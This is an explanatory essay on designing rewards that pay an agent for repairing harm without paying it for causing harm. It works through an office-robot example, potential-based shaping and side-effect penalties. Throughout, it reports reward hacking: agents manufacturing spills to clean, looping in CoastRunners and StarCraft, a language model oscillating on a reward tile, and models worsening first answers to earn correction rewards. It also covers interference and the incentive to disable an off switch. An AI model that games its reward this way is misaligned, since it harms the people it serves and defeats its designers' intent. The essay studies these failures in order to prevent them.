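# Rewarding an agent for repairing harm without rewarding it for causing harm

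## The problem of paying for repairs

A repair bonus is a reward for fixing a harm, whoever caused it. Designers can use one to teach an artificial agent to make repairs. For example, a cleaning robot that gets a bonus for each spill it wipes up will learn to wipe up spills. But the robot can collect the bonus only when there is a spill, so if it is able to make spills, it can collect more bonuses by making them. Manufactured harm is harm that an agent causes, or allows to happen, in order to collect the bonus for fixing it. The design problem is to write a reward that gives credit for repair without letting the agent gain from manufactured harm.

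Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, considered scoring a robot vacuum by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They warned in a footnote that some clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and score well. In a later edition, the warning is in the main text, and the robot instead cleans up the dirt, dumps it all on the floor and cleans it up again.

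Small details of the scoring rule determine which of these tricks work. The University of Washington's *The Vacuum World*, teaching code for the same example, gives 100 points for each piece of dirt vacuumed up and subtracts 1 point per step and 1,000 points if the robot fails to return home. The code awards the 100 points by counting the dirt inside the robot, so emptying the bag onto the floor loses the same points that collecting the dirt again would regain, and the dumping loop earns nothing. A robot that could carry in dirt from outside would still gain points.

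*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a fictional office robot whose job is to clean up messes. If its designers reward it for cleaning messes, it may deliberately make messes to earn more reward. The paper classes this as reward hacking, meaning behaviour that satisfies the formal reward but defeats the designer's intent. In a companion example, a robot rewarded for not seeing any messes closes its eyes, so rewarding a clean-looking office instead of the cleaning creates a different loophole.

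### Terms

An agent is a system that chooses actions and is trained or designed to obtain reward. A state is the condition of the agent's surroundings at one moment, such as an office floor with two spills on it. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each situation. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number set by a formula the designer chose. An episode is a sequence of steps with a beginning and an end, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode.

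Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents improve by trial and error, looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The best policy can therefore include a step that loses reward if that step leads to a larger gain later. In manufactured harm, the agent loses reward by causing harm, then gains more by repairing it.

Many designers also apply a discount, which makes later rewards count for less. In the usual notation, which *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) follows, the return from the first step is

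G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and γ (gamma) a number between 0 and 1. With γ near 1 the agent gives distant rewards almost full weight. With γ at 0 only the immediate reward counts.

To decide how much good an agent has done, a designer has to compare the actual state with some other state, called the baseline. The simplest baseline is the starting state. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent penalized for every departure from the starting state would also resist changes it had no part in, including the actions of other people. A more refined choice is a counterfactual, a state that would have come about if the agent had acted differently, for instance if it had done nothing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) similarly defines a baseline as the state that a "default"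 or "safe" policy would have produced.

Suppose a visitor spills coffee on a clean floor and the robot wipes it up. If we compare the floor with how it was at the start, nothing has changed, so the robot earns no credit. The robot does earn credit if we compare the floor with what would have happened had it stood still, because the spill would still be there. If the robot knocked over the coffee itself, the floor would have stayed clean without its actions, so wiping up only restores the floor to that state.

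### The office robot

An office robot has ten steps, and in each it can spill something, clean up one spill, or idle. Spilling and cleaning each reduce its reward by 1, and idling has no effect on its reward. Each spill it cleans also earns a bonus of 5. Rewards are not discounted.

The designer would like the robot to idle when the floor is clean, for a return of 0. The robot can earn more by alternating between spilling and cleaning. Spilling brings −1 and cleaning brings 5 − 1 = 4, so each two-step cycle earns 3, and five cycles earn 15. Over those ten steps, the robot receives 25 in bonuses, and the floor is wet after five of the steps.

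| What the robot does | Bonuses | Costs | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idles on a clean floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spills and cleans five times | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Cleans one spill left by a visitor, then idles | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Cleans the visitor's spill, then spills and cleans four times | 25 | 9 | 16 |

The general condition is short. Let b be the bonus, c the cost to the agent of causing the harm, and f the cost to the agent of fixing it. When the alternative is to idle, manufacturing harm pays if

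b > c + f.

Here 5 is greater than 1 + 1. The condition does not include the harm to the people in the office, because nobody has put that harm into the robot's reward.

Discounting changes the condition slightly because the loss from causing the harm comes one step before the bonus. The cycle now yields a net gain if γ(b − f) > c, which in the example means γ above one quarter. At γ = 0.9, the five cycles still earn about 8.9. A robot with γ = 0 would never make a spill and would wipe up any within reach, but it would not cross a room to reach one if walking reduced its reward at all, because it gives no weight to later bonuses.

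A smaller bonus makes cleaning worthwhile and making new spills unprofitable if b is between f and c + f. With b = 1.5, the robot gains 0.5 by cleaning a visitor's spill and loses 0.5 each time it makes and cleans its own. But this range is only as wide as c, the effort of causing the harm, and breaking things often takes much less effort than mending them. The designer would also need to know c and f in every situation the robot might meet.

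The safe range vanishes when the agent can get harm to repair without losing any reward. Suppose a cup is sliding towards the edge of a desk, and steadying it gives the robot a reward of −1. Letting it fall and wiping up gives 4 with the original bonus and 0.5 with the reduced one. Any bonus large enough to make the robot clean at all also makes it better off waiting for the accident than steadying the cup.

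Testing can also miss the fault. Cleaning a visitor's spill earns 4 in a single step, while making a spill and cleaning it up earns 3 in two steps, so the robot deals with visitors' spills first. In an office with enough of them to fill all ten steps, it would behave perfectly, but with fewer it would start making its own spills once it had cleaned up the visitors'.

The same arithmetic applies to any objective that treats repair as good in itself. A bounty on a pest can make it profitable to breed the pest. A reward for correcting flawed first answers gives a language model an incentive to make its first answers worse. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) reports this exploit from its own codebase.

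### Loops that trained agents have found

Reinforcement learning has unintentionally produced behaviour much like the spill-and-clean cycle. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected machine behaviour, most of them first-hand. In one, designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units in battles in the video game StarCraft II. Some enemy units have shields that regenerate, and the agents learned to leave those units alive so that they only had to wait for the shields to recover before damaging them again. The agents were rewarded for the damage, and the game did the repairs, but as in the spill-and-clean cycle, they gained by making a rewarded event possible again.

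An agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a lagoon where three targets reappeared after each hit. Instead of finishing the race, it circled there, repeatedly catching fire and crashing into other boats, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

Language models can fall into such loops with no training on the task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave several models a text version of Boat Race, a small grid with a circuit of arrow tiles that give a reward. The prompts described neither the goal nor the reward. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off one arrow tile instead of going around the circuit, even after it noted the oscillation in its reasoning. It averaged 9.43 in reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, averaged 24.07.

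None of these agents broke something of value in order to repair it, so they support only one step of the argument, that agents exploit rewards for repeatable events. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini's loop earned less than honest laps did, which suggests that an agent may settle into a loop because the next reward is close, even when another policy would earn more. If so, an agent may still cause harm in order to repair it when honest work would earn more. In Çağatan and Zhao's experiments with smaller models, further training on the reward widened the gap between the reward the models received and a hidden score for what the designers wanted.

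### Four requirements

A satisfactory reward for the office robot has to do more than stop the cycle, since a robot with no bonus would never spill or clean anything. It should meet four requirements.

- The agent should repair harm that other people or nature caused. When a visitor spills coffee, the robot wipes it up.
- The agent should repair its own accidents. If it knocks over a cup while turning round, it cleans up that spill too.
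- The agent should gain nothing by causing harm. Spilling and then cleaning should never bring a higher return than leaving the floor alone.
- The agent should not wait for a preventable harm to happen. It steadies the sliding cup, even though a fallen cup would give it something to clean.

The plain bonus of 5 meets the first two requirements and fails the others. Fixing one failure tends to cause another problem. If the designer withholds the bonus for any spill the robot caused, the robot loses reward by repeatedly spilling and cleaning up. But it also loses reward by cleaning up after an accident, so it will leave its own accidental spills on the floor. If the designer gives the bonus for cleaning up accidental spills but not deliberate ones, someone has to tell the two apart, and the robot gains reward from every deliberate spill that is mistaken for an accident.

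A robot with a strong enough reason to prevent spills might stop people from carrying coffee. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed that some penalties for side effects similarly give agents an incentive to block irreversible changes, even those caused by others.

### Approaches and open questions

Designers have four broad ways of trying to meet the requirements.

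- They can pay for the state of the world, as the later edition of *Intelligent Agents* recommends with its one point for each clean square at each time step.
- They can compare the outcome with a counterfactual baseline, so that the agent earns credit only for the difference it made.
- They can cut the causal route from harm to reward, so that effects passing through harm the agent caused do not count in its favour, an idea related to *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022).
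- They can keep the bonus and charge the agent for the harm it causes, as lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Agents* (2022) suggest in asking whether to add a large penalty for dumping dirt.

The choice among them turns on four questions.

- Does an agent need a separate payment for repair at all, or will it repair well enough if the designer pays only for good outcomes?
- Should an agent earn credit for undoing its own damage, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) treats as desirable in some cases and undesirable in others?
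- Can the agent shift the baseline against which the designer measures its credit?
- Can the designer identify the party that caused a harm reliably enough to exclude that party from payment?

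## Paying for the state of the world instead of the act of repair

A designer who wants a clean office can penalize the office robot for dirt instead of rewarding it for cleaning. Suppose the robot loses 2 points for every step that ends with a dirty floor and 1 point whenever it spills or cleans.

If the robot spills coffee on a clean floor, it loses 1 for the effort and 2 because the step ends with the floor dirty. It loses another 1 by cleaning up in the next step. The cycle that earned 3 under the repair bonus now loses 4, while idling on a clean floor still gives 0. When a visitor spills something, cleaning it up at once loses the robot 1 but avoids a loss of 2 in that step and every later one. At the start of a ten-step episode, cleaning up gives a return of −1, compared with −20 for leaving the spill. Even in the last step, cleaning is better, at −1 instead of −2.

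Let d be the charge for each dirty step, n the number of steps left including the present one, and f again the cost of fixing the harm. Repair is worthwhile if

n × d > f.

A robot that makes a spill and cleans it up k steps later gets a total reward of −(c + f + kd), where c is the reward it loses by making the spill, f is the reward it loses by cleaning it up, and d is the charge for each step the spill remains. This is a loss for every positive d. The repair bonus had to lie between f and c + f, a range that could be very narrow. The charge only has to be high enough to make cleaning worthwhile, and setting it too high does not bring back the cycle of spilling and cleaning.

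The strongest argument that repair needs no reward of its own is that the agent can be rewarded for the state of the world instead. If the designer wants a clean floor, a penalty for dirt already makes cleaning worthwhile. The designer doesn't have to find out who made the mess or know how to clean it up. Randløv (1998) makes the second point more generally in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish magazine article on teaching a computer to ride a bicycle, which says that the trainer only needs to specify which states are good and which to avoid. Randløv's agent was penalized for falling over and learned to balance a simulated bicycle after about 500 falls on average.

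Instead of deducting 2 points for each dirty step, a designer can award 2 for each clean one, much like the point per clean square in the later edition of *Intelligent Agents*. In an episode of exactly ten steps, the two schemes are equivalent because the change raises every policy's return by the same 20 points. They differ if the robot can influence when the episode ends. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer runs in tasks that terminate. Deductions can favour shorter ones. A robot faced with a stain it cannot remove would do better to drive into its dock and end the shift, if docking stopped the deductions.

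### Extra rewards and the bicycle that rode in circles

Although a charge on dirt gives the right incentives, an agent may learn slowly from it. Suppose the robot has to fetch a mop from a cupboard six steps away. It loses 2 at each step whether it heads for the cupboard or wanders about, so it can't tell which moves were useful until it has completed a repair. Designers often respond by adding rewards for progress, which is called shaping. The lecture slides *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) give the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. The owner rewards it first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, and later for picking them up.

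Rewards for progress can go wrong in the same way as a repair bonus. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a particular place. Klassen (2016) quotes their account of the first attempt in another set of slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The agent collected reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal, then moved away again without penalty.

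Klassen simplifies the problem to a row of a few places, with a reward of 100 points for reaching the goal at the end. Each move loses the agent 1 point, and each move towards the goal earns an extra 3. A step forward therefore earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, for a net gain of 1. Without discounting or a time limit, the agent can repeat these two steps until it has far more than 100 points, so it has no reason to finish.

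Parr describes a similar failure in robot soccer. A designer who wants the robot to score adds a reward for getting the ball, and the robot "vibrates", touching the ball again and again without trying to score. DeepMind (2020) gave the same explanation for the boat that circled in CoastRunners, where the targets along the course were meant to guide it. Developers who train language models to correct their own answers also use a progress bonus and have to watch for the same fault.

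In all these cases the agent earns reward for moving in one direction and loses nothing, or too little, for moving back. The repair bonus works the same way, since the agent earns reward for cleaning up a spill and loses nothing, or too little, for making one.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add guidance without creating such loops. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

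F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves back, much as a shopper pays a deposit on a bottle and gets it back on returning the bottle. In Klassen's example, potentials that rise by 3 from place to place still add 3 to each forward move, but they now take 3 from each backward move. A step forward and a step back lose 2, exactly as they did before the designer added any guidance.

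Suppose the office robot has Φ(clean) = 5 and Φ(dirty) = 0. Without discounting, it gains 5 by cleaning and loses 5 by spilling, so a cycle of spilling and cleaning nets 0, or −2 once effort is subtracted.

The general result comes from adding up the extra rewards along a whole path, with each one discounted:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later state. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps only the two ends remain:

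γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The extra reward therefore changes every policy's return from that state by the same amount, so the best policy is the same with or without it. This is the policy-invariance theorem. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal, because the identity holds for every policy.

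People sometimes summarize the theorem by saying that a cycle earns no shaping reward. Parr states this for γ = 1, where it is correct. With discounting it is generally false, as the robot shows at γ = 0.9:

| Two steps, starting from a clean floor | Extra reward, step 1 | Extra reward, step 2 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spill, then clean | −5 | 4.5 | −0.95 |
| Idle twice | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.95 |

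Not counting effort, the robot gets −0.95 whether it spills and cleans or leaves the floor alone. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects the common claim about such cycles. Individual moves around a cycle can bring extra reward, and the total need not be zero, but no policy can raise its return by looping. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) gives the total for a cycle of L steps as (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀), which for the robot is (0.81 − 1) × 5 = −0.95.

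The theorem also means that a potential can only make a good policy easier to learn, so the incentive to repair has to come from the charge on dirt. Suppose the designer drops that charge and keeps only the potential, with γ = 0.9 and an episode that never ends. The robot receives an extra 4.5 for cleaning up a visitor's spill. It then loses 0.5 in every step that the floor stays clean, and the discounted sum of those losses is exactly 4.5, which cancels the gain. Cleaning also takes 1 off the robot's reward, so it does better to leave the spill. Idling was the best policy with no charge on dirt, and adding the potential doesn't change that.

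### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any extra reward that is not potential-based may lead to a worse policy, unless it only rescales all rewards and leaves preferences unchanged. In Parr's version of the result, every extra reward that is not potential-based changes the best policy in at least one environment.

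A bonus that is not potential-based need not change the robot's behavior in every environment. For example, if the designer keeps the charge of 2 and adds a bonus of 1.5 for each cleaning, the robot behaves as before. Spilling and cleaning loses 2.5, and letting the sliding cup fall and wiping up loses 1.5, while steadying the cup loses only 1. But if the cup falls and the robot wipes up within a single step, the floor is clean again before the charge applies. Letting the cup fall and wiping up then gains 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the robot stops steadying cups. The original bonus of 5 would be too large even in the first office, where a spill-and-clean cycle would gain 1.

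Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that every non-trivial environment has safe extra rewards that do not fit the potential-based condition. A designer who knows the environment well enough can use one of these rewards. Other designers can use the potential-based form, which is the only additive reward based on transitions that is safe in every environment.

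Even then, revising the potentials carelessly can reward the robot for spilling. Suppose Φ(clean) rises from 5 to 8 between two steps, with no discounting. If each step uses only the potentials current at that step, a robot that spills before the change and cleans up after it gets −5 + 8 = 3, or 1 after subtracting the effort of 2, while a robot that idles gets nothing. The correct method, which Bahrpeyma sets out from 2012 work by Devlin and Kudenko, subtracts the old potential of the state the agent leaves from the new potential of the state it enters. The idle robot then also gets 8 − 5 = 3, so spilling no longer has an advantage.

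### Episodes that end

The telescoping sum leaves a term for the last state, γᵀΦ(s_T), which shrinks to zero if the task never ends but remains if it does. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The good ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the bad one has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Starting from a state with potential 0, the agent gets 100 + 10γ for the good ending and 1,000γ for the bad one, so it prefers the bad one whenever γ is above about 0.1.

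Grześ sets the potential to zero at whatever state an episode stops in. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also apply this rule to episodes cut off by a time limit. The effect of keeping the ordinary potential instead depends on the episode's length and the discount. Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept it at their time limit of 324 steps, where with γ = 0.99 the leftover term was at most about 4 percent of the largest potential. The office robot has only ten steps, and at γ = 0.9 a clean floor at the end would leave it an unintended bonus of about 1.7.

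Setting the potential to 0 at every ending has a side effect during training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents to cross small grids, some of them divided by a line of lava with one gap in it. The potential was −1 at the start and rose towards 0 at the goal, so an agent that stepped into lava jumped to the highest potential. When the potential was based on straight-line distance, stepping into lava halfway along earned an extra reward of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole episode the extra rewards come to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so stepping into lava is never the best policy. But agents did it often early in training. Among agents with the wider of two fields of view, 53 percent of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava with this potential, compared with 23 percent without shaping.

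The theorem applies to the policy that is best once learning is over. It does not protect against harm the robot does while it is still learning, which is a serious gap if the robot learns in a real office.

### The same best policy, but different learning

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments also include a close parallel to the repair bonus. In 20 runs, agents received a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. None of them learned the task, and after training they looped in almost every episode. An agent could collect about 2.0 in discounted bonuses by moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares, but at most 1 for reaching the goal. When the experimenters put the same distances into the potential form, 17 of 20 agents learned the task. The only difference was whether agents lost reward by retreating, so this is good evidence that the missing penalty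 causes the loop.

Other results are less favourable to potentials. On the lava grids, agents learned faster with potentials based on the shortest walkable path, but potentials based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit. On grids with an ordinary wall, and with the narrower field of view, 3 of 10 agents with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all 10 unshaped agents did. In the failed runs, agents collected more undiscounted reward by running out of time than by reaching the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected this caused the failures, so they shifted the potentials to reverse the difference. Two of 10 agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

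In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), Wiewiora proved that for several standard algorithms, adding a potential leads to the same updates as starting the agent with different estimates of how good its actions are. This helps explain why the choice of potential matters so much for learning. The potential acts as a first guess, and agents can take a long time to recover from a poor one. Müller and Kudenko showed that the potential also has to suit the agent's other starting estimates. They gave agents on a 25-by-25 grid an ideal potential, equal to the best return obtainable from each state. Agents whose estimates started at 0.01 learned quickly, but those that started at −1 or 1 had still not settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps. Adding a constant to the potential can correct this mismatch without changing the best policy, though it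 can distort the extra rewards for moves that end the episode.

Forbes and colleagues found a larger drawback in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game where rewards are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for exploring. Three earlier methods for making such bonuses safe held back learning so much that none did better than the unmodified bonus. Their own method did better than the unmodified bonus, and it adjusts the bonus only when the bonus would change which action the agent prefers.

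The results from the 20 looping agents suggest that a plain bonus is risky when the agent can undo its own progress. A designer may be tempted to go back to one because agents learn from it faster.

### Can the designer score the state?

A state-based reward is only as good as the designer's measure of the state. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* uses a household robot that cleans three rooms as its main example. It concludes that a proxy reward, which stands in for what the designer really wants, must meet demanding standards to be safe to optimize.

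Even the simple charge on dirty floors can fail. If a stain will not come out, the robot loses 2 at every step whatever it does, so it has no reason to steady a cup or wipe up a new spill. The designer can fix this by charging for each spill separately. The charge also misses spills that appear and disappear between two measurements. And if the charge depends on what the robot sees, the robot can avoid it by closing its eyes, like the robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

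Defenders of the approach can reply that a repair bonus has the same weakness, because someone has to recognize both the damaged state and the repaired one to know that a repair has taken place. This is a good reply for floors, but it is weaker where a repair is easier to recognize than the absence of damage. A programmer can check that a bug is gone by running the test that used to fail, but nobody can count the bugs that remain in a large program. A penalty for each known bug would give an agent a reason not to look for more. In such cases, rewarding the agent for finding and fixing problems gives it a reason to look for them, which a state-based reward cannot easily do, but it also brings back the incentive to create them.

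### Restoring a state does not compensate the victim

Suppose someone slips on the robot's spill, gets hurt and misses an afternoon's work. If the robot then dries the floor, that restores the floor but does nothing for the injured person. Returning the world to an earlier state is different from compensating someone for what they lost in the meantime.

Potentials do especially badly here. In the undiscounted example, the robot loses 5 by spilling and regains 5 by cleaning, whether the floor was wet for one step or a thousand. The penalty of 2 per dirty step does grow the longer the harm lasts, but it only lowers the robot's reward. The person who slipped gets nothing, and the robot has no reason to help them once the floor is dry.

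The designer can answer part of this objection by including the victim's condition in the state. If the robot loses reward for as long as someone in the office is hurt and unattended, it has a reason to fetch help. Losses that leave no visible trace need a record. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, as Klassen describes it, an agent has to collect flags on a grid in order, and the state includes which flags it has already collected. Similarly, an office state could include a list of uncompensated losses, and the robot could lose reward for each one until somebody compensates for it. The robot would then have a reason to provide compensation without being offered a bonus.

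However, someone then has to decide what counts as a loss and how much would make up for it, which is much harder than checking a floor. Some losses also have no remedy. If the coffee destroys the only copy of a manuscript, the robot receives the same penalty from then on whatever it does, so it had a strong reason to prevent the accident but has no reason to make amends afterward.

### The four requirements

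A state-based reward meets all four requirements in the simple office if the measure is suitable and the charge is high enough. The table compares it with the original bonus over ten undiscounted steps. In the last two cases, the cup can fall only during the first step.

| Situation and choice | Bonus of 5 per cleaning | Charge of 2 per dirty step |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor's spill: clean at once | 4 | −1 |
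| Visitor's spill: leave it | 0 | −20 |
| Clean floor: idle | 0 | 0 |
| Clean floor: spill and clean once | 3 | −4 |
| Robot knocks over a cup by accident: clean up | 4 | −3 |
| Robot knocks over a cup by accident: leave it | 0 | −20 |
| Sliding cup: steady it | −1 | −1 |
| Sliding cup: let it fall, then clean up | 4 | −3 |

The robot repairs other people's spills and its own accidents for the same reason, and nobody has to distinguish deliberate spills from accidental ones. It makes these repairs only if enough time remains. If a repair takes an effort of 15, the robot will start it with eight steps left but not with seven, because the total penalty for leaving the spill for seven steps is only 14. In an episode that never ends, with γ = 0.9, it would accept an effort of up to 20.

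The robot gains nothing from spilling in order to clean. It could still spill for another reason, such as taking a delivery shortcut that earns it more than the penalty for the spill. Whether it should spill in that case depends on how well the penalty of 2 reflects the harm to people in the office.

The approach does best on the fourth requirement. If the robot prevents a spill, the floor never gets dirty and needs no cleaning. If it repairs one, the floor has already been dirty for at least one step, and cleaning takes effort. A spill that is certain to happen therefore reduces the robot's total reward by at least 2 + 1 = 3, so the robot will accept a penalty of up to that amount to prevent it. If the cup has only a 50% chance of falling, the limit is 1.5, which is still enough to make steadying it worthwhile.

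The same calculation applies when a visitor walks in with a full cup of coffee. If the robot can block the doorway for an effort of 1, it gains by doing so whenever the chance of a spill is above one third. The visitor may have every right to bring in coffee, but the penalty depends only on the state of the floor.

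## Measuring credit against what would have happened without the agent

A designer may want to credit the robot only for the difference it makes, instead of penalizing it for every mess. The reward is then the difference between how the office turned out and how it would have been without the robot.

### Difference rewards

Wolpert and Tumer developed this idea for groups of agents that share a goal, such as the routers that direct traffic through a network. Let G be a score for the whole group's result. Each agent's difference reward is

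D = G(with the agent) − G(without the agent).

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes one version of this measure as how much the group's score would have changed if the agent "had never existed". It is called the wonderful life utility, after the film in which a man sees what his town would have become without him.

Suppose G is 5 if the office floor is clean after the last step and 0 if it is dirty. Spilling and cleaning still reduce the robot's reward by 1 each.

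| What the robot does | G with the robot | G without it | Credit | Return after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans a visitor's spill | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Leaves a visitor's spill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Idles on a clean floor | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Spills and cleans once | 5 | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| Knocks over a cup by accident and cleans up | 5 | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Knocks over a cup by accident and leaves it | 0 | 5 | −5 | −5 |

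The robot earns the full 5 for cleaning up a visitor's spill, but nothing overall for making a spill and then cleaning it up. It still has a reason to clean up its own accidents, because it loses 5 if it leaves one.

The robot cannot change G(without the agent), so it can raise D only by raising G. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general rule. If an agent's reward is G minus a quantity that depends only on the other agents' moves, raising that reward always raises G.

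This also limits what the subtraction can achieve, because the robot ranks its options the same way under D as under G. If the designer chose a bad G, such as 5 points for every act of cleaning, the robot would again earn 5 points by spilling and cleaning, since nobody would have cleaned without it. If G is the charge of 2 per dirty step, the robot behaves as it did before, still blocking the doorway when a visitor arrives with a full cup.

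Subtracting the counterfactual does help agents learn. In a large group, the effect of one agent's choices on G is hard to separate from everyone else's, and *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* explains that the subtraction removes much of this noise. It also makes the reward a better measure of contribution. Under the plain charge on dirt, a robot that cleans a visitor's spill at once gets −1, while a robot that idles in a spotless office gets 0. With the counterfactual subtracted, the robot that cleaned gets 19 and the idle robot still gets 0. This matters to a contractor who can turn the job down, but not to a robot that has to work anyway.

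The sliding cup shows why G should count how long the harm lasts. If G depends only on the state of the floor after the last step, the robot gets 4 whether it steadies the cup or lets it fall and wipes up. If G drops by 2 for each step the floor is dirty, the robot gets 19 for steadying the cup and 17 for letting it fall and wiping up.

### Penalties for departing from a baseline

Researchers who want agents to avoid side effects have used a similar comparison as a penalty. Lindner and colleagues write the reward in the general form

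R(s) − λ · d(s, b),

where R is the ordinary reward for the task, b is the baseline, d measures how far the actual state s is from the baseline, and λ (lambda) is the weight of the penalty. The attraction is that the designer doesn't have to list everything the agent might break.

Most proposals use either the starting state or one of two baselines in which the agent does nothing.

- The inaction baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
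- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action only.

Suppose a visitor spills coffee in step 3 and the robot wipes it up in step 4. The clean floor differs from the inaction baseline in step 4 and every later step. It differs from the stepwise baseline only in step 4, because the floor would be clean in later steps even if the robot did nothing after step 4.

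Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed an early version of the inaction baseline, a world in which the AI was never turned on. To make that world well defined, they imagined sending the start signal through a wire with a tiny chance of failing. They also noted that every action changes something, if only the position of some particles. Their first suggestion was to measure impact by comparing millions or billions of broad quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange.

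### Relative reachability and attainable utility

A simpler measure of distance is how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline. This measure gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to fix this. They start with the reachability of a state y from a state x,

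R(x; y) = γᴺ,

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y by the quickest route and γ is a discount factor. If the agent can't get there at all, the reachability is 0. They then compare the actual state s with the baseline b for every possible destination, count only the losses, and take the average:

d(s, b) = average over all y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Suppose the floor can be clean, wet or permanently stained. In one step, the robot can turn a clean floor wet, a wet floor clean, or a wet floor stained. At γ = 0.9, the reachabilities are as follows.

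| Destination | From a clean floor | From a wet floor | From a stained floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wet | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Stained | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

If the baseline is a clean floor, a wet floor reduces the reachability of one destination by only 0.1, which gives a distance of about 0.03. A stained floor reduces the reachability of two destinations, by 1 and 0.9, which gives a distance of about 0.63, or 19 times as much. Without discounting, the wet floor has a distance of 0, because the robot can still reach every state from it.

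Attainable utility preservation replaces the list of destinations with a list of goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, R₁, R₂ and so on, in addition to its real task. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could get on that goal if it took action a in state s and then did as well as possible. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these values compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

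penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

They divide this by the total the agent could attain after doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. The auxiliary goals can be random, because a robot that breaks expensive equipment becomes worse at many different goals, probably including the one its designer intended. In one of their grids, five random reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect.

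The absolute value means that the agent is also penalized for becoming more capable. Turner and colleagues chose this to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. If the agent expects someone to shut it down, disabling the switch could increase its ability to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of the three baselines with three distance measures: simple unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They trained their agents on small grids for 10,000 episodes. For each penalty, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on what the designer really wanted, a score the agents never saw. A real designer would have no such score to tune against, so the failures are more informative than the successes.

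In one grid, a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carried a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent walked to a goal worth 50. Removing the dish did not affect how fast the agent could get there. Under the starting-state baseline, agents with relative reachability or attainable utility still took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is irreversible. Interference is when an agent blocks changes it did not cause, as it did here. Both inaction baselines prevented it.

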